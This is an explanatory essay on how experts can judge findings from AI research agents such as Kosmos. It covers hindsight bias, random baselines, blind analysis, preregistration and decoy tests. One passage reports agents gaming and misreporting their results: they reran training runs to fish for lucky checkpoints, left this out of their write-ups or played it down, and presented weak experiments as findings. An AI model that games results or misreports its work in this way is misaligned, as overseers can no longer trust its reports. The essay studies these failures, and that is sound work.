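A reader who does not know about the search will badly overestimate the evidence. Suppose a single test detects 80% of true effects and has a 5% false positive rate. A significant result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.05, or 16. Multiplying this by the 1.19 for an explanation from the earlier example gives 19, which would raise a finding's chance of being true from 5% to 50%. But if the analyst could choose from ten analyses and experts can explain 80% of false findings, noise will produce at least one significant result that experts can explain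 33.5% of the time. Even if true effects always led to a report, the likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.335, or about 3, and the finding's chance of being true would be at most 14%. With 50 analyses, it would be at most 5.7%, barely above the original 5%.

Real analyses of the same dataset overlap, so an agent that fits 100 models has far fewer than 100 independent chances. Large samples and strong effects also make it harder for a search to change the answer. The table therefore overstates the danger for some studies, but outsiders can't tell which ones without a record of what the analyst tried.

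Expert review can become part of the search. Suppose an expert tells a team that a finding makes no sense, and the team adjusts for another variable. This is often good practice, because an odd result may come from a real mistake. But if the team repeats the process until the expert is satisfied, the final result was bound to be plausible, so its plausibility is no longer evidence that it is true. Human analysts are only willing to start again so many times, but an AI agent can try another hundred models in 15 minutes for less than two dollars.

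## Human review of findings from AI research agents

AI research agents run analyses and write up the findings, so an expert reviewing a finding gets the pattern and its explanation together. The expert only has to agree with the explanation instead of coming up with one. Experts also have far more findings to review, because an agent can produce them faster than anyone can test them.

### When the explanation comes with the finding

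In the worked example with 1,000 candidate findings, experts could not explain 190 of the false ones, and those failures were the most useful part of the review. An agent that can write an explanation for nearly any pattern removes those failures. If true and false findings both come with an explanation, having one has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The review is then useful only if the expert can tell good explanations from bad ones.

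Agents are probably good at explaining findings, since a language model has read about more mechanisms than any specialist. By the earlier formula, a strict expert who knows 50 mechanisms can explain about 40% of false findings. With 200 mechanisms and the same strictness, the share rises to about 87%.

Other people can check a written explanation, unlike a hunch in an expert's head, but checking its facts may not be enough. In the chest X-ray study by Kayser and colleagues, factually correct explanations persuaded doctors to accept wrong diagnoses. A research report can likewise correctly state what a gene does, cite a real paper for it and still be wrong that the gene explains the data.

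### Kosmos and its 102 rated statements

Kosmos is a discovery system from the company Edison Scientific, and Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe how it works:

1. A scientist supplies a dataset and a research objective.
2. In each cycle, Kosmos runs up to ten tasks, some with an agent that analyses data and some with an agent that searches the scientific literature.
3. It adds summaries of the results to a shared record and uses that record to propose the next tasks.
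4. After up to 12 hours, it writes three or four reports, in which every statement cites either a piece of code or a published paper.

In an average run, Kosmos does 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches, executing 42,000 lines of code and reading 1,500 papers. The searches and analyses alternate, so Kosmos looks for explanations while it is still looking for patterns, and what it reads affects which analysis it runs next.

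To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues gave expert scientists 102 statements from three reports. The experts could not see Kosmos's code or sources and had to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. The table shows their verdicts, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of statement | Rated accurate |
|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% (47 of 55) |
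| Claim from the literature | 82.1% (23 of 28) |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 57.9% (11 of 19) |
| All statements | 79.4% (81 of 102) |

The interpretations contain the explanations, and they were accurate much less often than the factual statements they were built from. With only 19 interpretations, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%, but the gap between interpretations and data analyses is bigger than chance would usually produce. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically important. Their evaluators also noticed that it makes excessively strong claims.

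This was a much better check than asking whether the statements made sense, so although we know that about a fifth of them were wrong, we don't know how many of those an expert would have accepted after only reading the report. Kosmos's developers chose the three reports, which they described as representative. The system dates from November 2025, and agents have improved a lot since, so the overall figure is probably out of date.

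### A plausible pathway to diabetes

One of the Kosmos findings that Mitchener and colleagues present shows how an explanation can combine strong and weak evidence. Kosmos was searching for ways in which common genetic variants protect people from type 2 diabetes, and it found a variant with five genes nearby. The variant seemed likely to disrupt the binding of 12 transcription factors, proteins that increase or decrease gene activity. Kosmos then checked several databases to see whether the five genes were known targets of any of these transcription factors.

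One factor, ATF3, was significant (p = 0.042) because a database listed two of the five genes as its targets. Another match, between ATF3 and a third gene, had a p-value of 0.31. Without a correction for multiple testing, 12 independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 46% of the time. In its report, Kosmos tied the variant to stronger ATF3 binding and to changes in the gene SSR1, and called the result "a plausible protective pathway".

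Mitchener and colleagues then looked for independent evidence. They found that the variant lies in a stretch of DNA predicted to regulate SSR1, that SSR1 is the only gene in the area significantly associated with diabetes, and that earlier experiments had linked the gene to insulin. This is good support for SSR1, but none of it involves ATF3. A diabetes specialist might well approve the whole pathway because they recognised SSR1.

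Kosmos also produced an explanation that survived harder tests. In mouse brain data, the gene Atp10a became less active with age in neurons from a region that Alzheimer's disease affects early. Kosmos first checked whether related genes were compensating, but nine of them had declined too. It then proposed that the combined decline exposes a fatty molecule on the neuron's surface, which signals immune cells to eat the neuron.

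If the related genes had become more active, someone could have explained that as compensation, so the explanation alone was not worth much. But it implied that immune cells in the same brains should have more active genes for detecting the signal, and they did. Mitchener and colleagues saw the same pattern, though weaker, in mouse data from another research group, and a similar trend in human brains at an early stage of Alzheimer's. The pattern could have been absent from any of these datasets, so each one tested the explanation. However, the datasets only measure gene activity, and nobody observed immune cells removing the neurons.

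Experts caught at least one problem because they knew what the data could show. In a study of mice whose brains were protected by cooling, Kosmos concluded that cells were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA instead of making new ones. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data recorded how much of each substance was present at one moment, not how fast cells were making it. The data therefore can't settle the question, however biologically plausible the conclusion is.

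Kosmos had reached the same conclusion about recycling as the scientists who collected the data, without seeing their unpublished work. This agreement is good evidence that Kosmos analysed the data competently, but weaker evidence that the conclusion is correct, because both used the same measurements and could draw on much the same literature.

### Findings that arrive faster than tests

A typical Kosmos report contains three or four discovery narratives, each with about 25 claims. At the error rate the experts found, 15 to 21 claims in the whole report would be wrong. Each narrative is based on eight or nine pieces of work by the agents. Mitchener and colleagues assume that an expert needs two hours for one data analysis. If redoing each piece of work takes that long, checking a whole report would take 48 to 72 hours. A laboratory that started a run every weekday evening would need six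 to nine full-time staff to check the reports.

That only covers repeating the work on the same data. Testing a finding on new patients or new mice takes months. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that finding valuable discoveries is slow and depends on specialists, and that no automated method can reliably identify claims that are accurate, new and important.

Expert collaborators who had read Kosmos's findings along with its explanations estimated that a full run did the equivalent of about six months of their own work, and that longer runs produced more valuable findings. They may be right, but a longer run would also give them more chances to see something that makes sense to them, as happens when an analyst can choose from 50 analyses instead of one.

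### An audit with random genes

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, audited Kosmos on three problems in radiation biology. For each, they rebuilt the analysis and compared the result with a random baseline, running the same calculation on thousands of randomly chosen genes or gene sets, much as Venet and colleagues had done for breast cancer.

| What Kosmos proposed | Result in the data | Random genes or sets that did at least as well | Auditors' verdict |
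|---|---|---|---|
| Cells with more active DNA-damage genes respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that reacts to damaged DNA | Correlation of −0.40 in 4 cell lines | 75.6% | Refuted |
| The gene OGT predicts how far radiation turns down one group of genes | Correlation of 0.23 in 16 cell lines | 34.1% | Not supported |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation turns up another group | Correlation of 0.70 in 16 cell lines | 0.39% | Supported |
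| A set of 12 genes predicts whether prostate cancer will return after treatment | C-index of 0.613 in 248 patients | 1.66% | Ambiguous |

The claim about p53 is the most interesting for human review, because the biology behind it makes sense. Cells need other proteins to detect damage and activate p53, so cells with more of those proteins might be expected to react more strongly. Nusrat and Nusrat write that Kosmos "likely rationalized" the link in this way and built a convincing story around it. This is their conjecture, since they tested the numbers but didn't examine how Kosmos arrived at the explanation.

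The data leaned slightly the other way, and a biologist could explain that too, since cells better prepared for damage may repair it before much p53 activity is needed.

"Refuted" is too strong, because four cell lines could hardly have confirmed or refuted anything. They can be ordered in 24 ways, and 18 of those give a correlation of at least 0.40 in either direction. If all orders are equally likely, the chance of such a correlation is 75%, almost exactly what the random gene sets produced. Two of the 24 orders give a perfect correlation, so even a perfect result would have a p-value of about 0.083 and miss the usual threshold. A reviewer could have rejected the claim from the number of cell lines alone, without knowing anything about p53.

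The support for CDO1 is also weaker than it looks. Only 0.39% of random genes did as well, but that would still be about 78 out of 20,000 genes. If Kosmos picked CDO1 because it stood out in these data, we would expect it to stand out again when the same data are tested. The result is much more impressive if Kosmos had other reasons to pick it. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they used the same datasets as Kosmos and that independent ones would have been better. They suggest that Kosmos's reading about metabolism and stress may have led it to CDO1, but this is also a guess.

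A standard test of the prostate signature gave a p-value of 0.007, and patients whose score was one unit higher had about 2.5 times the rate of recurrence. However, 37% of the random signatures had an effect at least as large, while only 1.66% did as well or better on the C-index. The C-index is probably the fairer comparison, because the size of the effect per unit depends on how widely a signature's scores vary between patients, and the audit's methods do not mention adjusting for this.

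Three problems are too few to estimate how often Kosmos is wrong. But the audit does show that a random baseline, using only public data and simple statistics, could separate OGT from CDO1 even though both had come with a biological rationale.

### Reviewers who already knew the question

Experts may do better when they have worked on the same question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of access to Claude Opus 4.8 and extra computing power for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference.

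The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without trouble, but they had dropped their best ideas after small, weak experiments and presented the failures as findings. One reviewer, David Africa, wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". The other, Viet Nguyen, objected that an agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no useful signal existed.

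These reviewers looked for flaws in the reasoning and found them. They had spent months on the same question, so they knew which experiments would have settled it. They also knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher. There were only two papers, and neither was good, so we can't tell how often reviewers like these would reject good work.

Ordinary peer reviewers know much less about each paper. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments at the NeurIPS conference in which separate committees reviewed the same submissions. The committees disagreed on roughly one paper in four, and a new round of reviewing would have rejected around half of the accepted papers.

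A paper's acceptance also means little if nobody knows how many others its makers attempted. In *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) report all four of their attempts to have agents write a machine-learning paper. Three failed before producing a finished paper. A venue for AI-written research accepted the fourth after review by both people and AI systems. Someone who saw only that paper would have a much higher opinion of the agents than someone who knew about all four attempts.

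None of these studies mixed true and false findings from an agent and counted how many of each the experts accepted. The concern that experts would accept many false findings therefore rests on related evidence, such as the clinicians misled by biased models and the data scientists who missed planted errors. That evidence is fairly strong, but the people in those studies mostly had little time and little reason to be suspicious, unlike a scientist who is about to spend a year following up an agent's finding.

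### Whether checking is easier than producing

Human review could still keep up if checking research were much easier than doing it. This is often true in mathematics. Finding two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 and 97 work takes a single multiplication.

Proofs in a formal language such as Lean have the same advantage. A program checks whether the steps follow from the rules, and if they all do, the theorem is proved, even if it looks strange to an expert. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

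Empirical research has no equivalent. Rerunning an agent's code may take minutes, but it only confirms that the code produces the reported number. It does not show whether the agent discarded 99 other analyses, whether the pattern is a shortcut, or whether the explanation is right. To rate Kosmos's statements, experts had to redo analyses and search the literature, which is most of what Kosmos had done to produce the statements.

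Even a task with a clear score can be hard to check. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents tried to invent a better way to train a language model. The organisers compared the results with a recent human method that the models had never seen. After adjusting for training time, the best agent, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

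Both agents overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to get a good score by luck. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of ten runs will on average beat the mean by about 1.5 standard deviations. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

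The write-ups also explained in detail how the new methods worked, although the methods did very little. Owen and Bye say the write-ups were not directly untrue. A specialist could have followed the explanation, found nothing wrong with it and believed the method caused the gain. The researchers discovered the problem by reading the transcripts and checking the results, and conclude that a person would need to check all of an agent's research carefully.

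Kirgis and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful about AI systems checking research. They told their agents to get reviews from other AI systems, and the agents' reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. It also raised many of the problems that human experts later did, including that one agent had hand-picked the traits it studied. This suggests that AI systems may be able to recognise bad research before they can do good research.

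But as Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers were bad, so the AI reviewer may reject everything. A reviewer that rejects every paper catches every bad one, but its rejections are no evidence that a paper is bad (they have a likelihood ratio of 1). Another AI reviewing tool had recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that review too much weight. When they did respond to criticism, they mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of changing the research, which can make a paper easier to defend without making it more informative.

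### Choosing what to test

Nobody can test everything an agent reports, so experts may be more useful for choosing what to test first than for judging what is true. A wrong choice of test wastes an experiment but does not put a false finding into the literature.

Suppose an agent reports 200 findings, of which 10 are true, and a laboratory can test only 20. The table compares three ways to choose the 20, using the rates from earlier examples.

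| How the laboratory chooses 20 findings | True findings among them, on average |
|---|---|
| At random | 1 |
| From those that experts can explain (95% of true ones, 80% of false ones) | about 1.2 |
| From those that experts expect to hold up, if they are right 73% of the time | about 2.5 |

If the test confirms 80% of true findings and 5% of false ones, the laboratory that uses forecasts ends up with about two true findings and one false one, compared with about one of each for the laboratory that chooses at random. Asking experts to forecast therefore more than doubles the number of discoveries, while asking them to explain barely helps.

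The 73% comes from forecasts about published social science, and experts may do worse with new ideas. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. When one researcher preferred one of two proposals, others agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement was 49% after the researchers discussed the proposals in pairs. It reached 68% only for judgements they felt strongly confident about after the discussion.

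Baig and colleagues then built a test for AI models from 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had clearly preferred one. They estimate that other experts would agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. The other models did no better than chance.

The right answers in this test are experts' preferences, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. The 77% figure also covers only the clearest cases, so it overstates how well experts agree in general. But a commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculates that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, which is hardly enough for a considered opinion. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is larger, with 1,099 machine-learning proposals, but its answers are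 also human judgements, in this case conference reviewers' scores for soundness.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares AI-written proposals with papers that researchers published the following year. Experts who did not know which were which rated the AI proposals below the human papers. The gap was smallest for presentation and largest for expected success, and the AI proposals that resembled no human paper received the lowest ratings. If the experts are right, how well an agent presents an idea is a poor guide to whether it will work. The experts may also have rated the unusual proposals low partly because they were unfamiliar. Testing some of those proposals could show whether this happened.

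## Checks that do not depend on whether a finding makes sense

A team can test a finding in several ways that work whether or not anyone can explain it. Each test catches only some errors, and some tests work only if the team sets them up before anyone sees a result.

### Forecasts recorded before the result

The easiest check is to ask experts what they expect before showing them the finding. For the pneumonia records, that would have meant asking experts whether a history of asthma raises, lowers or does not change the risk of death, and how sure they were.

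Social scientists have begun to collect predictions systematically. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019), in *Predict science to improve science*, announced a website that collects forecasts of a study's results before the study begins. They object that people judge a result's novelty only after they know it, when hindsight bias already affects them. Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* traces the problem back to Lazarsfeld and his reversed findings about soldiers.

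Forecasts are best at catching findings whose direction has been reversed. Suppose experts correctly forecast the direction of 80% of real effects (an invented figure). Their forecasts will match 80% of true findings, 50% of findings that are noise, and 20% of findings that a coding error has reversed. A match is then four times as likely for a true finding as for a reversed one, but only 1.6 times as likely as for noise. If a finding has a 10% chance of being true and is otherwise noise, a match raises that chance to about 15%, and a mismatch lowers it to about 4%.

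One true finding in five would get that penalty. Vivalt writes in The Conversation's *Predicting research results can mean better science and better advice* that a surprising result may point to a flaw in the study, or may change how we understand the world if the study was sound and the result replicates. A mismatch with the forecast is therefore a good reason to check the code but a poor reason to reject the finding. A match can also mislead, as it would have in the COPD trial with the swapped groups.

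A forecast takes a few minutes, and averaging several helps. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked 208 academic experts to forecast how 15 treatments would affect people's effort on a task. The average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual ones. Academic rank, citations and field made no difference to accuracy, so there is little reason to wait for the most senior person. Experts were more accurate than non-experts overall, but no better at ranking the treatments, and ranking is closer to what a laboratory needs when it chooses which findings to test.

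If the findings come from an AI research agent, someone has to turn them into questions before the expert opens the report.

### Reasons the opposite might be true

An expert who has already seen the result can still try to explain its opposite. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988), Hal Arkes and colleagues gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses. They told some of them which diagnosis was supposedly correct, then asked how likely they would have thought each one was without knowing that. Fewer of these neuropsychologists showed hindsight bias if they first had to give a reason each diagnosis might be right. This reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, as in Slovic and Fischhoff's experiment with scientific results.

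The exercise takes a couple of minutes and is useful even if the bias persists. An expert who explains both directions equally well has just shown that the original explanation is no evidence for the finding. It would be better still to give both explanations to a second expert, who does not know the result, and ask which direction is right. (This second step is a suggestion, not something Arkes and colleagues tested.)

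The check fails when the expert gives a weak reason for the opposite finding just to finish the task. It also can't show that a finding is true. Even if the expert can explain only the reported direction, the pattern may be noise that happened to go that way.

### Blind analysis

In the early 1930s, the physicist Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. His calculation depended on an angle in the apparatus, nominally 340 degrees. According to UBC's lecture slides *Blind Analyses*, he measured the true angle only after finishing the rest of the analysis, so he could not know the result while he worked. He warned that it is easy "to unconsciously work toward a certain value".

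In a blind analysis, a computer program alters the data, and the researchers make all their decisions before it reveals the real results. Stanford News (2015) describes three ways to alter the data: adding random noise, adding a systematic bias, or scrambling the labels. Richard Feynman and other physicists noticed that new estimates of physical constants were suspiciously close to the published ones. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) argue in *Blind analysis* that other sciences should adopt the practice.

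Suppose asthmatic patients die 3 percentage points less often than others, and the program secretly adds 5 points to the difference, so the analysts see +2. They can still look for impossible ages and missing values, but they don't know whether the true difference is positive or negative. However, they can see when a particular choice lowers the estimate, so someone determined to get a low number could keep making such choices. Scrambling the labels prevents that as well.

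Blinding also changes how people look for mistakes. Researchers usually check their code harder when a result looks wrong, just as Dunbar's biologists checked harder for contamination. If they have to finish debugging before they see the result, they can't stop early just because it looks right.

In an experiment reported in *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project* (2023), 120 teams answered the same questions with the same data. Fifty-nine teams blinded their analysis by planning it on altered data, and 61 preregistered. The blinded teams departed from their plans less often, with a Bayes factor (a likelihood ratio for comparing two hypotheses) of about 71. The two methods took about the same time. The study did not measure which teams got closer to the truth, and MacCoun and Perlmutter say that researchers still need to test how well blinding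 works.

Blinding looks well suited to AI research agents. Miao and colleagues' agents diverged as they saw their results, and blinding would remove that feedback, provided the agents have no access to the real labels. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* explains that blinding requires at least two parties, one to alter the data and one to analyse them. A team that gives its agent every file on the server lacks this separation, because the agent can also read the original data.

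Blinding the analysts does not remove a shortcut from the data. Restoring scrambled labels also adds a step where someone could swap two groups, the mistake that reversed the COPD trial's results.

### Preregistering for the next language model

Preregistration is hard to arrange when a language model produces the data, because the researcher can generate the data at any time. Suppose a researcher has a model read food diaries and judge whether people ate less after a diet programme. The researcher can reword the instructions and rerun the model until the programme seems to work, and only then preregister that wording.

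Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose committing to a model that does not exist yet:

1. Work out the procedure on current models.
2. Preregister the exact instructions, settings and analysis, with a rule for which future models count.
3. Wait for a company to release a model that fits the rule.
4. Run the analysis once on that model and report the result.

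Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models looked for AI-written text among 100 peer reviews from 2020, before AI writing tools were widely available. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. There had been no diet programme, and the later day had fewer calories about half the time. They recorded a false result if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the later day at least 53% of the time.

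Across 20 models and 11 sets of instructions and settings, 17 of the 23 false results about reviews and 32 of the 44 about diaries disappeared with the next model. Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own experiment. The first eligible model came out six days later, and six of the previous model's seven false results disappeared with the new one.

The disappearance of 73% of the false results on the diary task is less impressive than it looks, because any run had about a 76% chance of falling short. Of the 184 usable published runs on that task, 44, or 24%, reached 53%. Instructions that had produced a false result on one model were hardly more likely than any others to do so on the next. This helps the method because it leaves the researcher with little to exploit. But the fresh run would still have confirmed a false claim about a quarter of the time, because 53% is a very low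 bar for 100 diaries. Statistical significance would have required 59%, which only two of the 184 runs reached.

Someone who preregistered on a random day during the study would have waited a median of only 10.3 days for the next eligible model. When Thomas and colleagues built real effects into the diary data, the next model detected them about as often as a repeat with the same model did. The protocol would not help if old and new models shared a bias, perhaps from similar training data. It also applies only where a language model does the measuring, so a finding about hospital records would still need to be tested on new patients.

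### Naming a feature and testing the name

A team can name the feature a model seems to have found, measure it separately, and test whether it predicts anything in new data. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, did this with judges' decisions about which defendants to jail before trial in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. A model given only a defendant's mug shot could partly predict the decision, but nobody knew what in the face mattered.

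Ludwig and Mullainathan were worried about what they call the Rorschach test problem. If they looked at the model's output themselves, they might just project their own ideas onto it. So they gave the work to other people:

1. Software generated pairs of artificial faces that were as alike as possible, except that the model gave one a higher chance of jail.
2. Fifty-four people guessed which face in each pair had the higher chance, and learned the right answer after each guess. They started near chance and reached 67% accuracy after 30 pairs.
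3. These people described the difference in their own words. Nearly 40% mentioned how well groomed the person was.
4. Another 343 people rated real mug shots for grooming.
5. The researchers tested whether those ratings predicted the model's output and the judges' decisions.

The ratings predicted both. Judges jailed the least groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points more often than the best groomed quarter, compared with a gap of 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent offences. When the team repeated the procedure with grooming held constant, people named a second feature, a heavy face, which made release more likely.

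If people had imagined the difference in grooming, the separate ratings would have been unrelated to the model's predictions. But grooming on its own explained about 2.5% of the variation in those predictions, so the name captures only a small part of what the model learned.

Ludwig and Mullainathan also tried the procedure on a feature they already knew. They generated pairs of faces that differed in age, without telling people this, and 81.5% of the descriptions mentioned age or hair colour. So people can name an obvious difference when there is one. A harder test would use pairs that differ at random and count how often people still agree on a name for the difference.

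The team kept 19,009 cases untouched until the journal had accepted the paper, then repeated the main analyses on them and got similar results. This protects strongly against overfitting, including the kind that builds up as researchers try one model after another, but less well against shortcuts, because all the cases came from the same county. If people arrested in some circumstances look dishevelled, and judges react to the circumstances rather than to their appearance, the pattern would appear in the untouched cases too. Tests in new hospitals likewise failed to reveal that the tumour signature mostly measured tumour size, because it kept working there.

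### Grandmasters and unseen positions

Chess allows a stricter test because a strong program can supply the right answers. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for new ideas in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They extracted patterns of activity in its neural network associated with particular plans, then tested whether four top grandmasters could learn from them.

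Each grandmaster first tried a set of puzzles based on these patterns, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same patterns. All four grandmasters did better on the new puzzles. On one pattern, a grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles but two of the four new ones.

Another grandmaster chose the same move as AlphaZero in one puzzle, then studied its analysis, explained the plan fluently and wrote, "Seems convincing to me." But in a later puzzle based on the same pattern, the player rejected AlphaZero's move. Anyone who had asked only for an explanation would have concluded that the player understood the idea.

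Before involving the grandmasters, the researchers tested the patterns on an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), reports that the weaker AlphaZero learned more from examples of a pattern than from a baseline of random positions from AlphaZero's games. The researchers' requirements for a teachable pattern removed 97.6% of the candidates, so the grandmasters studied very few of them.

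Four grandmasters solving a few puzzles each is not much evidence. They might have improved after studying any of AlphaZero's games, and a comparison group that studied randomly chosen games would show how much the patterns themselves helped. Few other fields could mark an expert's answers this way.

### Experiments

New data can confirm that a pattern is real, but finding its cause usually takes an experiment. Experiments that test what a model relies on can be quick. DeGrave and colleagues, for example, edited the markers on X-rays and reran the model.

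Questions about the world take longer to answer. To test whether grooming affects decisions, Ludwig and Mullainathan asked people to act as judges and showed them criminal records with faces altered at random. The participants were more likely to jail defendants whose faces looked less groomed or less heavy. Because the alterations were random, the defendants' circumstances cannot explain the difference. But the participants were not real judges, and an experiment in real courts would be much slower and might be unethical. A drug trial can take years, so few findings will ever be tested by experiment.

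### Decoy findings

Unlike the checks so far, which test findings, a decoy test measures the reviewers by mixing false findings in with real ones and counting how many of each they accept. Airport security does something similar when software adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

Suppose a team gives its experts 20 established findings and 20 decoys, without labels and in random order. The experts accept 18 of the established findings and 14 of the decoys. (These numbers are invented.)

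likelihood ratio of an approval = (18/20) / (14/20) = 0.9 / 0.7 ≈ 1.29

If 10% of a discovery system's findings are true, an approval raises the odds that a finding is true from 1:9 to 1:7, a probability of 12.5%. A rejection is more informative. Its likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33, which lowers the probability to about 3.6%.

Forty findings give only a rough answer. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.93 to 1.77, so the chance after an approval could be between about 9% and 16%. The experts may be slightly useful or no use at all. With 200 findings of each kind and the same acceptance rates, the interval would run from 1.16 to 1.42. At ten minutes per finding, the small test would take each expert nearly seven hours and the large one about 67, so it makes sense to spread a large test over months of ordinary reviewing.

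The choice of decoys matters more than the number. The team could make some by reversing established findings, make others by running the discovery system on scrambled data, and include patterns it has already traced to shortcuts. It should record the experts' results separately for each kind, because they may catch most of the reversals and miss nearly all the patterns from scrambled data.

Invented decoys may be too implausible, and experts who reject them will look like better judges than they are. The established findings can also be too easy, because an expert who has read about one will accept it from memory. The team therefore needs true findings that are well tested but not yet widely known, and these are scarce. They should also be surprising, since the team is testing how well experts judge surprising findings.

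Telling reviewers that there are decoys may make them more suspicious. That is fine if the team keeps adding decoys to its everyday reviews, but it makes the test's results misleading if the team runs the test only once.

### What to do first

The order below is a proposal. There is direct evidence for some of the steps, but none that this order works better than another.

1. **Write down a forecast before reading the report.** It takes a few minutes, and the chance is gone once the expert knows the result.
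2. **Ask how the team found the pattern.** The answer should say how many analyses it tried and whether it blinded or preregistered them, because nobody can add those protections later. If there is no record, treat the finding as an idea to test, or calculate an m-value if the finding is important enough.
3. **Have someone check the data and run a random baseline.** This should include the group labels and the codes for missing values, even if the result matched the forecast.
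4. **Give a reason for the opposite result before explaining the reported one.** This should reduce hindsight bias, though nobody has shown that it leads reviewers to reject more false findings from AI agents.
5. **Name the feature precisely and test it on data from somewhere else.** A different hospital is better than more patients from the same one, and better still if it collects its records differently.
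6. **Run an experiment if someone is going to act on the stated cause.** A hospital that only wants to predict which patients will get worse may not need one, but a hospital that plans to change their treatment does.

Decoys test the reviewers rather than any one finding, so they belong outside this sequence. A team should run a decoy test before it counts approvals as evidence, and repeat the test when it changes its reviewers or its discovery system.

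A reviewer with only 15 minutes can probably make the forecast, ask how the team searched, and come up with an explanation for the opposite finding. These checks are enough to decide whether someone should spend a day on the data, but not to approve the finding.
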